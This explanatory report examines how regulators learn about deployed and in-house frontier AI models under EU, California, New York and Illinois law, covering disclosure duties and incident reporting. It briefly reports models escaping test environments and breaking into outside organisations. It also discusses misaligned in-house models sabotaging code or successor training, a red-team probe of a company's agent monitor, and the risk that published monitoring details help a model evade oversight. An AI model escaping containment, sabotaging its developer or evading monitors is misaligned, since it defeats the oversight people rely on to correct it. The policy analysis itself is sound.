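# What regulators can learn about how frontier AI is deployed, and whether they can correct mistakes

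## What does a regulator need to know about deployed frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those used in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies train them. The company that trains a model is its developer (called a "provider" in EU law), and deployment means putting the model to use, whether by the public, other businesses or the developer's own staff. Laws usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

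Much of what can go wrong with a frontier model shows only after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that tests before release cannot fully predict these problems, because a model's effects depend on the people and tools around it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already argued for giving regulators "visibility" through disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection. Legislators have since acted on part of this. The EU AI Act has put duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

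California's SB 53 is partly an attempt to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that do not work if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and uses that evidence to inform later rules. This approach depends on the right information reaching someone who can use it.

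### The parties and their powers

Several parties usually handle a frontier model before it reaches users. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes hosts, application providers, users and affected people. A host runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. The host may be the developer or a cloud company, as when Microsoft offered Mistral's models on Azure. An application provider builds a product on the model, as Duolingo did with Duolingo Max, a language-learning application in which learners interacted with OpenAI's GPT-4. Affected people, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter enters into a chatbot, may never use the product themselves. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT.

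Public bodies differ in what they may do with what they learn. Under the AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can impose fines. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the incident reports but leaves lawsuits to the attorney general.

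The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly test models. When Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024, both were called AI Safety Institutes and got access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. Such agreements are light and flexible, but they depend on continued goodwill.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body needs to make much use of reports: the security to keep them from leaking, the technical competence to understand them, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. California has split these among several institutions. An emergency-management office gets the reports, the attorney general can sue, and much of the technical expertise is inside the companies.

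### Information asymmetry

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a relationship knows relevant things that the other does not. Conversations about suicide on ChatGPT are an example. OpenAI runs the product, so it can search the conversations for warning signs and grade the model's answers. In October 2025 it reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025 would include about 1.3 million such people a week.

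In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate from public sources how often chatbots respond badly in such conversations, but the available data were incomplete. OpenAI had chosen to publish quality scores, but it gave some only as graphs or relative changes, without absolute numbers, and gave none for models older than GPT-4o. The researchers had to piece together the number of American users from web-traffic estimates. They found that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot by share of use, as of May 2026.

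The developer does not know everything either. A parent or a doctor may know what happened after the conversation ended, which OpenAI's logs cannot record. Stein and Dunlop grant that even developers, hosts and application providers have only partial information, and that it is often unclear what to measure. Outsiders can learn about public products from signals such as user complaints and press coverage, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside its developer produces no such signals.

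### Three kinds of post-deployment information

Stein and colleagues sort the information that deployment produces into three kinds. Different parties hold each.

| Kind of information | Examples | Who can observe it | What outsiders can get unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Which applications run on which model; volume of use by industry or region | Hosts, including developers that host their own models | Business surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's; web-traffic estimates |
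| Application-level usage | What people use the product for, such as CV screening or therapy; whether it can browse the web | Users, each for their own use; application providers; hosts, though customers expect them to keep the data private | Chat logs that users donate; field tests |
| Impacts and incidents | Injuries, discrimination, near misses; refused requests and closed accounts | Users and affected people; developers, for misuse on their own systems | News reports, public incident databases, surveys of affected people |

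Each kind of information is weak on its own. If rejected job applicants complain of discrimination, a regulator cannot tell from the complaints whether an AI model had any part in the decisions. Integration data could show that many employers screen CVs with the same model, and usage data could show whether the model ranks candidates or only summarises their papers. With all of this information, a regulator could tell whether the fault lies in the model, in which case one correction by the developer would help every applicant, or in how one employer used it.

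Governments have good reasons not to collect all of this information. Chat logs are private, and figures on use by industry can show competitors where the gaps in the market are. Companies required to publish misuse statistics could be tempted to look less hard for misuse. And if a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can run copies on their own machines, so there may be no sizable hosting company to ask for data.

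### From an event to a changed rule

A mistake leads to a correction only if someone notices it, it meets a legal definition, somebody reports it, the receiving body analyses the report, and a company then changes its practice or a legislature changes its rule. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reviewed the existing arrangements for defining, monitoring, reporting and analysing incidents and found them inconsistent with one another, with the largest gaps in monitoring and reporting.

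Problems with deployed AI can be hard to notice because the signs are scattered among cloud companies, application providers and users, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single party sees them all. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were incidents in running services and may not have harmed anyone, so the figure is better evidence of the limits of automated monitoring than of how often injuries go unseen. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that gradual harms, such as growing dependency on a chatbot or slow, subtle persuasion, rarely produce a discrete event to report.

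The legal definition then determines which of the events that are noticed count. California's definition sets a high threshold, covering mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The losses multiply. In an invented example, 100 events occur in a year that a regulator would want to know about. People notice 60% of them, 20% of the noticed events meet the legal definition, and companies report 90% of those. The regulator receives about 11 reports (100 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 10.8).

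| Invented scenario | Noticed | Meet the definition | Reach the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 12 | about 11 |
| Companies file every report they owe | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| People notice every event | 100 | 20 | 18 |
| The definition covers 60% of noticed events | 60 | 36 | about 32 |

Widening the definition would triple the number of reports, while full compliance by the companies would add only one. The shares multiply, so the largest gain comes from raising the smallest share, which is the 20% that the definition lets through. Filing already works, so a regulator that focused on late filers would be putting its effort in the wrong place.

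This simplified arithmetic treats each share as independent of the others, but severe events are probably both easier to notice and more likely to meet the definition. It also assumes that whoever notices an event has the duty to report it, which is false when a patient or a schoolteacher sees the harm and the developer does not. And 32 reports are better than 11 only if somebody has time to read them. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty burdens the receiving authority as well as the companies, and that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

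Analyzing an incident takes more than a description of the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need after an accident with an AI agent, a system that takes actions with software tools rather than only answering questions. The list includes logs of what the agent did, details of the system and information about its tools. Public incident databases, which draw mostly on news articles, contain none of this, but developers and the businesses that deploy the agents can collect it.

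### A broken rule and a false assumption

The information a regulator needs from the chain also depends on what it is trying to learn. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework explaining how it limits severe risks. In it, the developer promises to run dangerous tests in an isolated environment, but one of its engineers connects the test machines to the internet. The promise and the machine logs are enough to establish a breach, and the attorney general can then pursue the case.

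Suppose every developer isolates its tests exactly as promised and models still get out. Nobody has broken a rule, and there is no one to sue. The regulator needs to find out that isolation as the whole industry practises it fails to contain models, and it cannot learn this from one company's file. It needs comparable accounts from several companies, including those that did everything right. It also needs reports of near misses, since a common weakness may show up many times before it hurts anyone. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

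Incidents in the summer of 2026 made this possibility more immediate. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that an OpenAI model escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its Claude models at three outside organisations. The two companies have separate engineering teams but had trouble at the same point, which suggests a shared weakness but does not prove one, because each may have made its own mistake.

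Compliance with a common standard is less reassuring for frontier AI than one might expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI risk-management standards predate frontier models and address narrower systems, and that newer frontier practices are often inconsistent with established risk management. Regulators can also share false assumptions. According to Kwon and Casper, current laws inherit from product regulation the assumptions that development ends before deployment starts and that danger comes from outside users.

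California moved toward wider incident reporting within a few months. OpenAI itself asked for an amendment that would require monitoring for potential serious incidents while models are in training or under evaluation. In September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to work out how reporting could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the agencies' proposals, which include wider incident reporting. These were recommendations, and the definition in the law had not changed.

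### Counts and rates

Reports, once they arrive, invite people to count them. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events reported

If the number of reported incidents doubles, the product may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have started paying attention. A regulator needs to know how much the product is used to turn the count into a rate, and changes in that rate reflect changes in danger only if the share of incidents that get reported holds steady.

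Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much reported incidents can differ from estimates of actual events. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. They also estimated the number of conversations in which an American user sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. That estimate rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million, a factor of 1.7. All conversations in which people sought such support tripled, from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%.

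This result is less certain than the figures suggest. The researchers based the 60% for 2024 on OpenAI's grading of its own models, in conversations OpenAI described as challenging, and assumed it applied to every other company's chatbot. Chatbots may well do better in ordinary conversations. The researchers' simulation gives a 58.6% chance that the rate fell while use grew and a 9.8% chance that the situation was getting worse on their measure; the remaining cases were inconclusive. A regulator with the power to request Google's figures for Gemini could use them to replace some of the guesswork.

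Rankings of companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI and Alphabet both serve enormous numbers of people and attract the press coverage that incident databases draw on, so the ranking doesn't show whose models are safer. A single underlying failure in a widely used product can also produce many entries.

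Existing estimates of the missing denominator, the amount of AI use, are rough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written for insurers, compared an index of AI use with an index of incidents and found use rising substantially faster. It had only three annual data points, and its incident index did not separate near misses from actual harms. Reporting delays also distort incident rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases usually record an incident by the date of the report, which can come days or months after the event, so the latest period tends to look safer than it was. The paper borrows a method from epidemiology that estimates the usual delay and corrects the recent counts before dividing them by use.

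Even with a good rate, a regulator would still not know whether to act. In the self-harm estimate, the chance of a bad response fell by almost half, but the number of bad responses grew by 1.6 million.

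## What must developers disclose about their models, including those used only in-house?

Developers of frontier models must give regulators and the public some information even when nothing has gone wrong. They have to write a policy on severe risks, describe each new model at release and, in some places, report on the risks of using models inside the company. As of December 2026, these duties were in force in the EU and California. New York's and Illinois's laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

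### The EU's rules

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and to give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to also assess and reduce the severe risks those models pose.

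The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but Kwon and Casper point out that the Code determines when many of the obligations begin for companies that sign. A signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a Safety and Security Framework, and a Model Report on each model it places on the EU market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and evaluate other models. The American laws require a description of intended uses but not of actual ones.

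### California's three documents

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

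A developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that many developers already publish at release.

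A large developer must also send Cal OES a non-public summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Companies can file the summary through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

All three documents concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. Harms that affect people one at a time fall outside this definition, however many people they affect. For example, SB 53 does not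 require OpenAI to publish its figures on suicidal conversations, or Google to produce similar figures for Gemini.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, though the wording differs slightly because a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

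The larger difference is how much control the regulator has. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any departure from quarterly internal-use summaries. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no official list of the companies that SB 53 covers. The New York office can also adopt rules that require further reporting, while Cal OES would have to ask the legislature for most changes.

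New York started preparing before the law took effect. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal was open, the department had set quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries, and the attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' safety frameworks. The centre's help should give the office some of the technical competence that an emergency-management agency such as Cal OES lacks.

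Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law requires the ownership statement from January 2027, and the safety framework and a yearly independent audit from January 2028. It is less clear when the transparency report and the internal-use summary are first due. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, sets no later date for either, which suggests that both begin in 2027. If so, a large developer would have to summarise its assessments for a year before Illinois required it to have the framework they are made under.

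The same version of the bill requires machine-readable risk summaries, which would make companies easier to compare, but only if they measured the same things.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who must disclose | What | When | To whom, and whether public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; summary of training data | Documentation on request | Documentation to the AI Office; summary public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
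| EU Code of Practice (in force for signatories) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Safety and Security Framework; Model Report | Model Report when the model enters the market | AI Office; the full Model Report is not public | As above, for breaches of the Act |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
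| California SB 53 (in force) | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Transparency report | At or before release | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Cal OES; confidential | $1 million per violation |
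| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | The same three documents, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, but the office must agree to the internal-use schedule; ownership statement every two years | As in California, but to the Department of Financial Services; list of filers public | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
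| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework from 2028) | As in California | The same three documents, plus an ownership statement | As in New York, but ownership statement every year | As in California, but to the state's emergency-management agency | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

State penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million (3% of revenue), while a single violation in California could cost it at most $1 million (0.005%). A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold must publish the basic transparency report in California and New York, but the main penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers.

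### What a regulator can learn from the documents

California made disclosure mandatory in SB 53 because its legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The law specifies which subjects a company must cover but lets the company decide how much detail to give. The bill does not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Each company sets its own tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two companies can both report that a model is below the threshold and mean different things.

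A developer may volunteer information about how its model is used, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic published detailed test results and reported a large jump in the model's hacking ability before releasing it. Anthropic also said that its staff had used the model widely late in its development, and that those using it had become four times as productive on average.

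A regulator could learn from this that a model the public could not yet use was already doing a large part of the work at a frontier developer. But an average fourfold productivity gain could mean that everyone worked four times as fast, or that a few research teams gained far more while most employees gained little. The figure also doesn't show which tasks the model did, how long it worked without supervision, or whether anyone checked its changes to the next model's training.

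OpenAI said that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. A regulator can learn from this that a model took part in producing its successor, but would still need to know whether Codex could change the training run itself or only suggest changes to an engineer.

Descriptions of safeguards are harder to rely on, because a developer can be honestly mistaken about how well its safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues cite an exercise in which David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its in-house agents. He found several new vulnerabilities. Before the exercise, Anthropic could have described the monitoring honestly in a system card and still given readers too much confidence in it. This was one test at one company, so it doesn't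 show how common such errors are.

SB 53 would not have made those errors punishable, because its ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

### Why models used in-house are different

Developers often give their own staff models that are more capable and less restricted than the ones they sell. Filters and training make a public chatbot refuse dangerous requests, but the company's researchers may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that a company accepts the extra risk because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, the company controls the computers, and refusals get in the way of research.

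In-house models can also do more than those offered to customers. They may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite a model's standing instructions, and could direct it towards a harmful goal, either on purpose or through a badly written prompt. A customer who misuses a chatbot can usually do much less damage.

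The most valuable in-house use is AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A misaligned in-house model, one that departs from what its developer intended, could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successor's training data, and customers would receive the result months later. A regulator that checks only released models would see only the end of this process.

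The two main papers on the subject define an internally deployed model differently. Kwon and Casper mean a model available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work there, such as research or training, even if customers can also use it. The broader definition makes more sense for disclosure, because releasing a model publicly doesn't change the risks of letting it alter the company's training code.

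### When the laws begin to apply

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to its researchers in February and releases it in August. Under SB 53, the developer's published framework must cover internal use from the start, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a large enough model. Cal OES should receive quarterly summaries of any assessments the company makes of internal use, so it could get two before August. The public transparency report isn't due until August, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and the company doesn't have to publish one if it never releases the model.

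In the EU, the company would also submit the Model Report in August, when it places the model on the market. Until then, the main document covering the model would be the company's general Safety and Security Framework.

Kwon and Casper think the AI Act's wording suggests that it covers purely in-house models, because the Act applies when someone puts an AI system into service "for own use", and a general-purpose model comes under the Act once it is part of such a system. The main exception is for systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A model that only helps researchers study other models might qualify, but one that also moderates customers' posts probably would not. A coding assistant shared by research and product teams falls between these cases, and Kwon and Casper call the boundaries untested.

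California and New York explicitly cover internal use. Both states require a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. A company might count fifty researchers using a model all day as extensive use, or it might count only use by its entire staff. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a company might argue that the law doesn't cover a model used only in California.

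The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper find that the bill's enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally, so they would not cover models used only in-house.

### Who decides that a change is material

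Developers usually release public models in versions, because customers want a product that stays the same for a while, but in-house models can change every week as staff retrain them and connect them to new tools. Someone therefore has to decide when a changed model requires a new assessment, and the laws largely leave that decision to the developer.

Under the EU Code, a signatory must reassess a systemic-risk model when its capabilities change materially, but the signatory decides which changes are material to its safety case. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a new transparency report. The attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its own test, but SB 53 doesn't set how strict the test must be. For in-house models, neither California nor New York defines which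 changes require an update between the periodic summaries.

Small changes add up. In a hypothetical example, a team updates an in-house model every week, each time raising its score on a hacking test by 2%. The company treats an increase of 10% or more as material.

| How the company measures a change | Largest change it finds in a 13-week quarter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Against the previous week's model | 2% | No reassessment all quarter |
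| Against the last model it assessed | More than 10% by week five (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.104) | Reassessment in week five |
| Against the last model, but only at the end of the quarter | About 29% (1.02¹³ ≈ 1.294) | Reassessment after 13 weeks |

In the first case, the company can truthfully report that it made no material change, even though its model has become almost a third better at hacking. A regulator could prevent this without choosing the threshold itself by requiring companies to measure changes from the last assessed version and to report at fixed intervals as well. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose that developers report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

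### Who can read the confidential filings

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their internal-use risk assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that requirement among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysis names the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents and Anthropic as a supporter.

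The final law exempts the summaries from California's public-records act and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff who need to know their contents. The legislature said that releasing such reports to the public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a strong reason to keep a description of an unpatched weakness secret, but a less persuasive one for withholding a figure such as how often staff review a model's work.

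Confidentiality also limits which officials can learn from the summaries. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES and the attorney general share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but the provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. The anonymised yearly report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 covers only incidents. Legislators who might tighten the rules on internal use therefore have no clear way to obtain the main evidence about it.

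New York's law expressly allows its office to send internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and the shared summaries stay exempt from public-records requests. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. A regulator could then compare how filings in several states describe the same model, although a state that received only summaries could share only summaries.

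Redactions in the public documents raise a similar problem. A company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not itself give Cal OES a right to see that text. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

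### What fuller disclosure would contain

SB 53 and the EU Code both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it. They propose a list of questions in four groups.

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the in-house models relate to public ones; scores on tests of coding and AI research; the share of internal computing that runs on them | How far the company is ahead of its public products, and how quickly it is automating its research |
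| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How much damage a model could do before anyone noticed |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors | Whether anyone has tested the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; roughly how many employees have access; how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour | Who could misuse a model, and who would stop it |

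The share of training changes that a human reviews is probably the most useful item on this list, and a company could report it without revealing any code. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, a regulator could see that the company had started to rely on its models to check one another, and could ask why. The figure would need a common definition, since a company could otherwise raise its share by counting a hundred trivial reviewed edits as a hundred changes.

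The test scores are less promising. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, but they acknowledge that the most capable models may be close to the maximum score on both. Once every model scores that high, the scores no longer show which one has improved.

### The objections

Developers can reasonably object to some of these disclosures. If a company reported a sudden rise in the computing power that goes to its in-house models, rivals could infer that it was training something new, months before release. They might respond by speeding up their own automated research, which would make the risk worse. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies give the details to regulators or auditors first and publish them later, or publish only normalised figures. This answers most of the commercial objection, since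 a regulator can learn how fast a company is automating its research without competitors learning it too.

Security is a more serious concern. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker evade the monitoring, whether the account was published or leaked from the regulator's files. A misaligned model that came across it might use it too. The proposed answer is again to publish summaries and share the details through secure channels. Sharing details privately has some precedent. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in the UK and the US access to non-public versions of their safety filters, and used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen the filters. Anthropic also gave METR internal documents and answered its questions for a review of the risk that Anthropic's models could sabotage the company's work. But these exchanges were voluntary and involved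 specialists. A state agency that collected such details from every developer would be a more attractive target for hackers and would need stronger security.

The burden of reporting depends on what regulators ask for. Reliable tests of long research tasks need a lot of computing power and careful design, and a company that updates its in-house model every week cannot run them for every update. Reporting after major updates or every 90 days would reduce the burden, and developers already run many of these tests before a public release. Most of the other questions on the list concern facts that a well-run company should know anyway, such as who has access to its most powerful model.

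The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure could discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report. Charnock and colleagues grant that confidentiality cannot remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads. They reply that a developer benefits from finding a dangerous practice before it causes an accident. That is true of the company as a whole, but a manager facing a launch deadline may not want to look for one.

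SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the company assesses the risks of internal use. The attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't follow its framework, so a company that has committed to quarterly assessments could be sued if it simply stopped making them. The company can change that commitment, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

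## What must be reported when something goes wrong?

Safety frameworks and transparency reports are due on a schedule or when a model is released. An incident report is due only after something happens, so the developer must first recognise that the law covers the event. EU and American laws differ widely on which events they cover. In the EU, a single death can be enough. The American definition excludes many deaths but can cover an event that hurt no one.

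### The EU's duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. They must also inform national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

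The Act does not specify how long a delay may last, but the Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. A signatory must report a death or an infrastructure disruption even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was responsible.

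The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. If a company learned of a death on day 0 and resolved the incident on day 100, the AI Office would have a first account by day 10 and the full analysis by day 160.

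Under this system, companies report near misses only as background to a serious incident. A company with fifty near misses and no serious incident would have no incident report to file.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less reluctant to file, though act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

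Article 73 will separately require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients, to report to national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Because Article 73 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, companies should owe few if any reports under it before December 2027.

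In September 2025, the European Commission released draft guidance and a different template for Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance leaves out the duty on general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

One event could trigger both duties. If a hospital's triage software ran on a frontier model and a patient died after the software misjudged her symptoms, the software company would report to the national authority and the model's developer would report to the AI Office. But the developer might never learn of the death unless the software company or the hospital told it.

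China's reporting duty comes from cybersecurity rules rather than a law on frontier models. Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident to provincial authorities within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These rules would cover a major attack on an AI service, but probably not a model that deceived its own developer without causing a security incident.

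### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, but a developer has 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the Illinois law as enacted kept the 72-hour deadline and requires reports to go to both the state's emergency-management agency and its attorney general.

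The laws also count their deadlines from different events. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts counting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and the law does not specify whether that means noticing the event or realising that it qualifies as an incident. Suppose engineers find strong evidence on a Monday, and the company's lawyers decide on the Friday of the following week that the event qualifies. New York could expect a report by the first Thursday. In California, the company could argue that its 15 days began on the second Friday, making the report due 26 days after the engineers found the evidence.

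All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

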